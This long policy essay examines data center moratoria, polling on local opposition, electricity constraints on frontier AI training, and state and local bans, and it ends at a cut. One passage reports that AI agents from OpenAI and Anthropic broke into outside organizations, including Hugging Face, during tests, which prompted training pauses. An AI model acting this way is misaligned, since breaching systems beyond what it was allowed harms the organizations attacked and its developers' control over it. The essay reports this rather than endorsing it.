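A moratorium could delay frontier AI and still be a mistake. Some critics believe that people who fear AI shouldn't fight it with complaints about water, noise or electricity bills, because the tactic is dishonest, relies on weak facts or makes better rules harder to pass. Several of these critics take the dangers of advanced AI seriously.

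### Borrowed complaints

Suppose a man who fears that AI will cause human extinction tells a county board that he opposes a data center because of the noise, although he lives forty miles away. If the developer offers quieter fans, the man has to find another complaint or admit that the noise never mattered to him. If board members notice that his complaint was a pretext, they may start to doubt the neighbors who really can't sleep because of the noise.

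His defenders can answer that the board has to decide whether the fans are too loud, and his motive doesn't affect that. This is a good defense of someone who backs a true complaint for his own reasons, but not of someone who repeats a claim he believes is false. American courts don't always investigate the motive behind an official reason either. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted California's economic grounds for halting new nuclear plants without trying to determine the state's true motive.

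Sanders talks openly about losing control of AI, so it is hard to accuse him of hiding his motive. Nat Purser, writing in Asterisk, accepts that his concern is sincere but objects that his statement opens with the environment and electricity costs and leaves AI safety until last. She also thinks he is wrong to count Denver's pause as support for his cause, because it came from ordinary worries about land and power. One reader replied that mixing these concerns is useful, since people who worry about the environment or jobs may listen to a warning about AI from someone who takes their concerns seriously. The reader compared this to the movement for more housing, which unites free marketers with socialists. But a coalition can spread concern about AI only if its members mention AI, so the reader's argument supports campaigning openly about AI.

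### Why people oppose data centers

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centers "the proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself". If so, complaints about data centers are related to AI. Surveys only partly support this idea, and their results depend heavily on how pollsters ask.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports the reasons that opponents gave in their own words in April 2026. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, with water and energy at 18% each. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, a similar share mentioned costs such as utility bills, and 16% mentioned pollution. According to Zeale, 14% expressed a negative view of AI, 13% had a specific concern about it, such as misuse or privacy, and 12% worried about its effect on jobs. People could give more than one reason, so the share who mentioned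 AI could be anywhere from 14% to 39%.

People cite AI more often when pollsters give them a list of reasons. In May, Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* asked 1,000 people what they would consider if someone proposed a data center nearby. Higher energy or water prices came first, at 58.8%, followed by environmental harm at 50.4%, but 43.7% chose job losses from AI or automation and 36.5% chose AI changing society for the worse. Verasight questioned supporters as well as opponents, so the comparison with Gallup is rough. People given a list pick reasons they hold but wouldn't volunteer, but they also pick reasons that barely matter to them.

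The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) gave the same 3,200 adults both a list of factors and an open-ended question. Close to 80% of opponents said that all five listed factors, including the development of AI, had influenced them. When they explained their views in their own words, they most often mentioned "water", "resources" and "environment".

Polling also shows that people who dislike AI are more likely to oppose data centers. This finding comes from Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), which presents a survey made for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers built. People who think AI is bad for society tend to be pessimistic about other building projects too, but the gap between them and everyone else is far wider for data centers. Seb Wride, Public First's head of research,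 said the opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general", according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). But when his firm made people choose between considerations, they chose resources and costs.

Few opponents of data centers have experienced the nuisance themselves. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8% told the consultancy Milltown Partners they knew of a data center near their home. Milltown advises leading AI laboratories, which might prefer a dispute about AI's image to one about utility bills, but the Pew Research Center also found that living near a data center made little difference to people's views. The American Prospect (2026) argues the opposite, that "proximity breeds contempt", and cites Virginia, which has the most data centers of any state. The share of Virginians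 who would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, but that fall could have several causes, including the national change in opinion.

The best evidence against the proxy theory comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country barely moved, from 42% to 39%, so growing fear of AI can't easily explain the increase. Frequent AI users were also much less pessimistic than people who never used AI (29% against 54%), yet 60% of them opposed a local data center, close to the 64% of non-users. If fear of AI were the main reason for opposition, the difference in opposition between the two groups should be much larger.

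An earlier Harvard and MIT poll found that quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). The poll can't settle the question about AI, because Harvard's Salata Institute lists the effects it asked about as prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life.

Fear of AI is probably one reason many people oppose data centers, and the main reason for a minority of them. In a May Rainey Center poll, 48% of voters said the country should put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centers went overseas, while 28% preferred to make building at home easier. Moving a data center abroad does little for someone whose main fear is AI.

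### Water and electricity bills

In some places, good evidence supports the complaint about bills. Monitoring Analytics, the independent watchdog for the mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM, attributed $9.3 billion of a year's increase in the region's electricity costs to demand from data centers. That was 70% of the increase, according to *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026), which divides the sum among the region's households and gets $300 to $400 a year for each.

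This overstates what a family pays, because shops, offices, factories and the data centers themselves also buy electricity. If households paid 40% of the cost, each would pay about $140 a year, or nearly $12 a month. Some analysts also dispute the attribution. They say the price jump reflected PJM's forecasts of supply and demand, which have been wrong before, so the market's design increased the effect on bills.

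The claim is harder to defend for the whole country. Tran puts data centers at 26% of electricity use in Virginia but 4% nationally, and Axios lists old grids, hurricanes and wildfires as other causes of higher bills. Many people still blame data centers first. In a poll by the energy news company Heatmap, 53% held them responsible for rising power costs, up from 28% nine months earlier (Thubron, 2026, *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*). Purser adds that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, so some of the demand behind these costs comes from streaming, shopping and banking.

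Water is a weaker complaint nationally, though sometimes a strong one locally. Fortune (2026) reports that by 2030 AI's water demand could equal the household use of 6 to 10 million Americans. That is 2% to 3% of the population, and farms use far more water than homes do. According to Caltech, data center operators call worries about water overblown but concede that worries about electricity are warranted.

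National totals don't measure the strain on a town with a small aquifer. Tran notes that two-thirds of the American data centers built or proposed since 2022 are in regions where water is already scarce. In Newton County, Georgia, people near a Meta data center reported that their wells ran dry or became contaminated soon after construction began. The timing makes a link plausible but doesn't prove one, and any link would be to the construction, since the cooling systems were not yet running. Thubron mentions a construction site in Fayette County that used 29 million gallons of water without being billed while residents complained of low water pressure. At 300 gallons a day per home, that would supply about 265 homes for a year. The amount is modest for a county, but residents had good reason to object to a large customer paying nothing.

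Opponents can make an honest case about a particular aquifer or utility. They weaken that case when they say AI is using up the nation's water, because an official who knows the figures may distrust their other claims.

### A cause of the left

One writer who wants a treaty to ban superintelligence thinks Sanders has put that goal at risk by proposing a data center moratorium. Many voters already associate data centers with environmental complaints that the writer considers wrong, so opponents could use a left-wing senator's bill to call all AI regulation environmentalism in disguise. Every later safety bill would then have to overcome that suspicion. The writer would rather talk to legislators about biological weapons and nuclear deterrence, and would be happiest if the Sanders bill made a pause respectable to discuss and then failed.

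In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expects the damage to come from political moderates. The moratorium appeals to populists such as Sanders on the left and Hawley on the right, who have seldom turned their shared causes into law. Moderates can show that they are not against technology by denouncing the moratorium, and some Democratic moderates did so within hours of the bill's introduction, using words such as "idiocy". Supporters hope for a radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a milder version look reasonable, but Leicht argues that this requires moderates who want a milder version and says he saw none.

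Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national data center moratorium, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), and Senator Warnock supports one for Georgia. But Leicht also predicted that moderates who borrowed from the movement would leave out catastrophic risk. Warnock's conditions for lifting a moratorium fit that prediction, since none of them concerns AI safety.

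Voters are dividing by party too, although opposition remains broad. Annenberg found majorities against local data centers among Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%). The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a wider gap in a Politico poll about a site within three miles of home, which 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed. It also reports that opposition had grown faster among Democrats. The backfire argument requires this division to spread to AI regulation itself, which had not happened by July. Annenberg found that 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and the overall figure of 68% hadn't changed since the spring.

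Leicht also makes an argument that polls can't test. He thinks a coalition with so many aims would pass the popular parts of a pause and drop the difficult ones, such as export controls or an international treaty. American construction would stop, and the chips, money and researchers would gather elsewhere, perhaps beyond the reach of any democracy. He therefore considers a partial pause worse than none. Even a pause that delayed frontier AI could put it in worse hands. The argument is weaker against a county's refusal, because a developer that moves to Ohio remains under American law.

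### When the pause would end

Purser calls the Sanders bill's conditions for ending the freeze a "progressive policy grab bag" and thinks tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. She also asks what officials would do with the time a freeze would give them.

State measures have clearer limits. New York's order pauses state environmental permits for large data centers for up to a year, Brookings reports, while the state's environmental agency proposes ways to deal with their effects. Maine's legislature set an end date of November 2027 before the governor vetoed its bill. Neither plan made the end of the pause depend on the safety of AI models. The Sanders bill does, but its list of conditions is so long that nobody can guess when the freeze would lift. That uncertainty helps someone who mainly wants delay, but it makes bargaining harder, because a company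 won't concede much without knowing what it will get in return.

A shorter list might be enough for many voters. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% of likely voters would keep out a local data center that came with no rules on AI, and 38% would keep out one that came with safety guardrails. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and respondents may react well to almost any safeguard a pollster describes. A fairer test would offer another group a promise of lower bills and compare the results.

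### Moratoria in place of oversight

The Jacobin case for democratic governance calls blocking data centers "a tempting shortcut" that leaves the harder work of building oversight undone. Brookings makes a similar point about local rules, arguing that a pause may quiet residents for a while but is useful only if officials use the time to gather data, make secret deals public and negotiate with developers and communities.

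Purser's alternative is for Congress to protect employees who report dangers and to fund an AI safety institute that can require evaluations of frontier models. Leicht's is to begin with transparency and safety reporting, then build a closely supervised market for independent assessors, and legislate only on the failures those assessors find. He worries that a fight over moratoria will drag this technical work into presidential politics.

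Legislators have spent time on data centers. Tran counted more than 60 bills about them in Virginia in 2026, and Brookings notes that the Ratepayer Protection Act, which deals with household bills, has advanced in the U.S. House. None of this work restricts AI models, but it displaces oversight only if legislators would otherwise have regulated those models. Neither Purser nor Leicht names an AI bill that failed because of the fight over data centers. In Annenberg's surveys, demand for AI regulation did not change as opposition to data centers grew, which is evidence against both the fear that data centers distract the public from AI and the hope that they make the public pay attention to it.

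### Whether the direct route is closed

Two leading developers slowed AI directly for short periods in 2026, although many supporters of indirect routes chose them because they thought nobody would. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organizations during tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused again in September and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier".

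These pauses applied to training itself and took effect faster than a zoning board or a court could have acted. But the companies had strong reasons of their own to act, since their systems had attacked real organizations. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and neither gave the public a way to prolong the pause. A pause of a few weeks after an accident is weak evidence that a developer would accept a year's delay while its rivals continued. The pauses do show that managers can halt a training run when they want to, and that some of the people who build these models would like a slower pace.

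The White House rejected a slowdown, and President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* claims that opposition to data centers had "a huge impact" on the results, although a pollster can't easily separate that issue from the economy or the president's popularity. Since then, the most visible new pressure in Congress has been over construction, and it has come from House Democrats and Hawley.

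Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto of any ban on construction or training. The companies can pause again without waiting for Congress.

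## Whether electricity supply limits frontier training

A data center can wait years for a utility to supply power, even if no one has decided to slow AI. These waits have already changed how developers build. Whether they also delay frontier models depends on how easily the leading developers can get power in other ways. By late 2026, several were doing so for campuses of about a gigawatt.

### From application to connection

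Large American grids all handle new connections in roughly the same way, as Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains. A developer requests an amount of power at a particular site. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the site added, identify the equipment that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading it. The developer then either withdraws or proceeds to a second study, which determines the physical connection and produces another quote. If the developer accepts, it signs an interconnection agreement and the utility begins the upgrades.

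Before the agreement, applicants lose time partly because they depend on one another. For example, engineers may conclude that one campus needs a new transmission line, then study a second campus on the assumption that the line will exist. If the first developer withdraws, nobody builds the line, and the engineers may have to study the second campus again. After the agreement, applicants wait for construction. A region short of generation also needs new power plants, which can easily take more than five years, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells energy data to the industry.

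Good figures on how long data centers wait to connect to the grid are scarce. One often quoted number, 55 months, is the median wait for power plants, not data centers, that connected in 2023. A data center in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Texas has the clearest official timetable. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, received 225 new requests in 2025 through a system built for 40 to 50 large projects. ERCOT (2026) announced that it is therefore becoming the first American grid operator to approve large users in batches. Its chief executive told state senators in *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) that the first batch study would begin by September 2. The timetable runs to April 2027, and each project will receive a power allowance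 for each year from 2028 to 2032. For example, a campus might get 200 megawatts in 2028 and its full gigawatt only in 2031.

### Transformers and turbines

Utilities need transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, for most large connections, but delivery times are uncertain. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute NYU DRI, reports a wait of four or five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. The trade site Clean Power Press reports 24 to 36 months for large units. Neither is an official source, and the difference could move a campus's opening from 2029 to 2031.

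The evidence on large gas turbines is more consistent. Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, says they take more than five years from order to delivery, so one ordered now would on average start running in 2031. GE Vernova has orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts and expected to reach an annual output of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). At that rate it would need almost six years to fill them, though it plans to produce 30 gigawatts a year by 2030. Mitsubishi Power's regional head told S&P Global that the company's order books are full through 2030 (*Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026).

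A rich buyer can still get turbines sooner. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy's customers are willing to pay a premium for faster delivery, and Holbrook and colleagues see a resale market emerging for turbines from failed projects.

### The Texas queue

By June 2026 ERCOT was tracking requests from large users for about 474 gigawatts, some 90% of it for data centers. That is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts, set in August 2023. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that all the AI data centers in the world had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The requests for data centers in Texas alone came to about 14 times as much, but most of those data centers will never be built.

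Developers file many grid connection requests because applying costs little compared with building a data center. If a developer that wants one campus applies in five places and connects in one, withdrawing the other four applications doesn't reduce the amount of computing built. Cobler (2026) reported in *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy, grid regulators are close* that ERCOT itself says its demand forecasts are wrong because data centers apply too early.

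By late July, only about 205 gigawatts of these requests had qualified for the first study in the batch process. Among the projects that did not qualify, 315 had no suitable earlier study and 47 had not supplied the required computer model of their equipment. ERCOT also checks a sample of developers for documents such as land agreements and equipment orders. Developers must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, but this comes to $50 million for a one-gigawatt campus, which is small when the campus costs tens of billions. Even the 205 gigawatts is therefore a poor estimate of what developers would build if power were available.

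Far less capacity has connected than has been requested. lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's slides, counts 9.0 gigawatts of large loads approved to switch on by March 2026 and 3.9 gigawatts operating. The gap between the 439 gigawatts requested and the 3.9 operating includes duplicates, speculation and projects planned for the 2030s, so it doesn't measure how much the grid has stopped. Counting a request as lost computing would require showing that the developer had the land, chips and money to build and did not get the capacity elsewhere.

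Speculative requests can still delay real ones by taking up engineers' time and forcing repeat studies. According to OODA Loop's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, SemiAnalysis wrote in December 2025 that Texas had approved just over a gigawatt in the previous twelve months. OpenAI alone added about 1.3 gigawatts worldwide in 2025.

### Building power on site

Leading developers have responded to limited grid power mainly by generating their own electricity from gas. In 2024 the first Colossus data center in Memphis, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI), could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Other developers have since done the same on a larger scale. Holbrook and colleagues reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was about to open an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts for computing. Its more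 than 500 gas engines, each rated at 4.25 megawatts, can together produce over 2.1 gigawatts, which leaves a large margin for cooling and breakdowns.

Data center developers can avoid the five-year wait for large turbines by buying small engines. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that one developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, which had never sold power equipment.

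SemiAnalysis estimates that a power plant for a data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment typically costs about $5 billion. An investment manager at Carlyle, quoted in Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*, puts the average cost of a gas plant at more than $3,000 per kilowatt. If cooling adds 20% to the load, the 1.2 gigawatts needed would cost a similar amount, at least $3.6 billion before any spare engines.

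A lack of fuel or finance can stop an off-grid project. A remote campus may need a new gas pipeline. Lenders want a customer before they pay for equipment, and customers want a credible schedule before they sign. Off-grid power is also less reliable than grid power. Some projects plan for 99% to 99.9% availability until they connect to the grid, which means about 9 to 88 hours a year without full power.

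Permits are the obstacle that opponents can influence most. Regulators calculate how much a plant would emit in a year if it ran constantly. If that total exceeds 250 tons of a pollutant, most gas plants without steam turbines face a full federal review, which includes air-quality modeling and public comment and can add years. A developer can sometimes avoid the review by accepting a legal limit on fuel or running hours. Even in the fastest states, an air permit can take a year or more.

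SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 campus is in Memphis, but the company deliberately put the power plant just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, on land that an affiliate bought in July 2025. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit because it classed them as temporary. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved a permanent plant of 1.2 gigawatts. In New Mexico, by contrast, permit delays forced Oracle to switch from gas generators to cleaner fuel cells at a campus meant for OpenAI, and the pipeline was also late.

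SemiAnalysis expects about 3 gigawatts of American data center computing to run on power generated on site by the end of 2026, and counts firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site generation. In *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), the company suggests that more than 40 gigawatts of data centers could run this way by 2028. Its clients have an interest in this market, and an order can still fail for lack of a permit or a pipeline.

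### Batteries, flexible demand and existing plants

A grid that is short of power for a few hours a year can often serve a new data center the rest of the time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites a study by Norris and colleagues, which found that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centers if those centers cut back for 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. For a gigawatt site that costs $8.5 billion a year, the lost computing would be worth about $21 million. This approach needs no new power plant, so it could be among the fastest options, but the utility has to agree to it, and spare generation is of little use if the power lines to the site are already at capacity.

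Batteries can keep the chips running during those hours. The storage projects waiting to connect in Texas average about 2.4 hours at full output. At an illustrative $250 per kilowatt-hour, a battery that could supply a gigawatt for that long would cost $600 million. Builders can add storage quickly. Texas went from almost none in 2020 to 8.6 gigawatts in October 2025. Because a battery has to recharge, it can cover a short peak but cannot replace a missing power plant.

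Developers can also take over an existing plant or pay to reopen a closed one. Constellation Energy aims to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in 2027, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. Few closed reactors are fit to reopen, however. Taking power from a working plant is quicker but leaves less for everyone else. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved one such deal between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant and a 760-megawatt data center. In an emergency, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup power so that the plant can return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

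### Linked sites and sites abroad

Developers can split a training run across several sites. Most commonly, each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of data. The sites then exchange and combine the adjustments they have calculated, and update every copy before the next batch begins. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

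Epoch AI worked out how a 10-gigawatt training run might be split across many sites. It chose 23 American gas plants with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each and imagined a data center beside each one, connected by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process, and exchanging data between the sites would add less than a quarter of a second. A 100-day run would therefore take at most 5 days longer than it would at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

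The design is an illustration, and Epoch AI doubts that those particular plants could spare so much power. More links also cause more failures and make the engineering harder. Linking sites makes any one county less important politically, since the developer can replace it, but requires permits in many more places.

Developers could also avoid the American queues by building abroad, but they have so far made limited use of this option. North America had 80% of the planned power in the giant projects proposed in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). The Gulf has looked less attractive since the war in Iran, which Epoch AI thinks could disrupt the region's AI investments.

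### Waiting or building: a one-gigawatt example

Suppose a developer with a gigawatt campus in Texas's first batch has to decide in November 2026 whether to wait for the grid or build its own gas plant. This example leaves out the Texas pause on approvals, which the next section covers.

Colossus 2 is a fast but real example of building on-site power. By September 2026, 14 months after SpaceXAI's affiliate bought the Southaven land, the campus had about 946 megawatts for computing. At that pace, the Texas developer would have its gigawatt in January 2028, while the grid could start supplying it as early as 2028 or as late as 2032.

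| Full grid supply arrives | Months saved at Colossus 2's pace | Months saved if permits take another year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 0 | None; on-site power is 12 months later |
| January 2030 | 24 | 12 |
| January 2032 | 48 | 36 |

In the middle case the developer pays about $5 billion to save 24 months. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion at its full 1,531 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt, so the power plant adds roughly 13% to the cost of the data center. The true increase is a little smaller, because a grid customer also pays for its connection. The developer must also buy fuel, but it avoids a power bill of around $0.6 billion a year. If the developer insisted on large turbines and received them in 2031, it would do better to wait for the grid.

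Whether two extra years of operation are worth the plant's $5 billion cost depends on the price of computing. Cleanview says that an AI data center can earn $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, presumably each year. After annual costs of $8.5 billion, two extra years would bring in $3 billion to $7 billion, which may or may not cover the cost of the plant. But SemiAnalysis reports rents of up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year for large amounts of computing available soon. At that price, the plant would pay for itself in about six weeks. A frontier developer short of chips will build the plant, but an ordinary cloud company may prefer to wait. A later section covers whether the extra cost slows research.

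### Whether power is the binding constraint

CSIS calls electricity supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Works in Progress agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck, but argues that the country has enough of it and cannot connect it fast enough. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and called meeting that need a significant challenge. Both companies would benefit if governments made power easier to get.

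Epoch AI concluded in October 2025 that power was "unlikely to significantly slow AI scaling", and a newsletter two months later argued that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. At the time, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation, and it thought a plant of that size would be difficult. Less than a year later, OpenAI was about to open one, so developers got around the grid faster than even Epoch AI's optimistic analysis assumed.

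CSIS and Epoch AI can both be right, because CSIS is writing about the country's total capacity and Epoch AI about whether developers can keep scaling up their training. A shortage can limit the total while the richest developers keep growing. Growth at the largest sites fits this reading, since the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first in the world at about 946 megawatts. By November 6, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene campus was third with 824. These estimates are rough, and the true order could differ.

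Steady growth doesn't prove that the power shortage causes no delay, since developers might have grown faster without it. If the largest site would otherwise have doubled in size every eight months, it would have grown eightfold in two years. At the actual pace, that takes two and a half years, which is six months longer. Nobody has measured any such delay, and the delay to models would be smaller if developers linked several sites or used their chips more efficiently.

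Getting enough power will be harder over the next few years. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3.6 gigawatts by then. Developers may still build a larger site in time, since the biggest now take under two years to build, or they may link smaller ones instead. But if OpenAI tripled its capacity again in both 2026 and 2027, it would need to add about 11 gigawatts in 2027, more than half of GE Vernova's current annual output. If several companies grew at that rate, they would run short of equipment no matter how much they paid.

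## How far local and state opposition has got, and how much computing it has stopped

A developer with its own power plant still needs permission to build, which became harder to get in 2026. Voters backed limits on data centers almost everywhere opponents put them to a vote, and New York stopped issuing permits for large data centers. It is less clear how much computing the opposition has prevented, because opponents' counts of stopped projects include some that later moved, shrank or went ahead.

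### Public opinion

Most Americans don't want a data center nearby. Heatmap found seven in ten opposed in June 2026 (Rogelberg, *Data center hate is snowballing*, 2026) and 75% in August (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026). Annenberg found 61% opposed over the summer. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, only one in three people approved of the fast pace of construction (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026).

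People used to object mainly to the location. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which runs up to March 2025, mentions a survey in which a majority supported data centers in the abstract but most were skeptical of projects in their own communities. The Reuters/Ipsos result suggests that general support has weakened, although a person can accept data centers and still dislike how fast companies are building them.

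### Local bans and ballot measures

Local officials have good reason to listen to opponents. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board cancelled it. In Warrenton, Virginia, every council member who had supported an Amazon data center was out of office after the November 2024 election. Data Center Watch counted 396 opposition groups nationwide at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later.

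Many local governments start with a moratorium, which gives them time to rewrite their zoning rules. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* lists several examples. Coweta County, Georgia, paused new data centers for 180 days. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then permanently banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, which is smaller than many supermarkets.

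Some of these measures stop very little computing. Four Indiana counties had adopted moratoria by April 2026, but none of them had a data center, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, had only early-stage proposals there in its database. A moratorium in such a county stops no computing at first, but it removes a possible site for the next developer.

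The November 2026 elections were the largest test so far. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favored limits in 40, as Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for certain developments. Voters favored limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026 by November 4, according to Chen (2026) in *Election results 2026*.

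Opponents won these votes without much money. The group Data Center Resistance says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials began more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters rejected data center development. Opponents usually choose where to hold such votes, so the results probably overstate opposition in a typical town. Even so, no campaign for a national pause on AI has a comparable record.

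Many of the successful measures were narrower than bans or halts to all planned facilities, which is how Mother Jones describes them. Bonatesta counts 27 approved measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Eleven of these seventeen bans were in Ohio. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that the most common approach was a limit on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, and that some measures last only a fixed period, such as 180 days.

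For frontier AI, a 25-megawatt limit works much like a ban. It allows a small data center that serves local businesses, but a 1-gigawatt campus would use forty times that much power. A water limit is easier to meet. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. If Microsoft is right that its new design uses about as much water as a restaurant, a data center built that way could comply.

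National Law Review also notes that state law often protects projects that already have their approvals. The measures therefore mostly restrict future projects. They may also raise rents at existing projects, which would fit Depp's argument that a freeze protects those projects from competition.

### State legislation

State legislators have turned from attracting data centers to regulating them. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) compared about 300 bills from the years up to mid-2025 with 473 from the 2026 sessions. The share that offered or increased incentives fell from 32% to 11%, and nearly 90% of the newer bills dealt with problems data centers cause. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, and both sets include some bills in Congress.

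Few of these bills have passed. By the end of July 2026, states had enacted 47, of which 16 imposed new regulations, 9 cut existing incentives, and 12 ordered data collection or studies. Congress had enacted none. Bernard also found that concern about AI itself was almost entirely absent from state bills, even though it motivates some local activists. A state whose demands on water and electricity are met will therefore have little reason to keep blocking a frontier developer.

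#### Maine

In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, which would have lasted 18 months. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one particular project. The bill was an important political precedent, but it would have had almost no effect on computing. Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 megawatts of data center capacity planned in the whole state, or about half a percent of a 1-gigawatt campus.

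#### New York

On July 14, New York became the first state with a data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. For a year, the state's environmental agency will not issue discretionary permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. Applications the agency had already deemed complete are exempt. Officials will use the time to study environmental effects and write standards, and the governor's office says the moratorium will end once the standards are final.

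New York's data center moratorium, the first statewide one, halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). In May, very large electricity users requesting more than 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid, but not all of them were data centers, and many of the requests may be speculative. The data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that the pause would probably push investment out of the state. None of the largest frontier campuses described earlier is in New York.

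New York Governor Hochul is not trying to slow AI. Her office's *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* also promotes her support for AI research and says the state leads the nation in AI development. She wants to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centers and make developers pay toward the grid.

In June the legislature passed a stricter bill, which would pause permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for a year. The Sanders bill has the same size threshold. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that the bill would also permanently require data centers to pay separate electricity and water rates, invest in their host communities and buy a rising share of renewable power. The governor's officials called the bill complicated. On December 2 it had still not reached her desk,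 and supporters rallied for her to sign it, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

#### Texas

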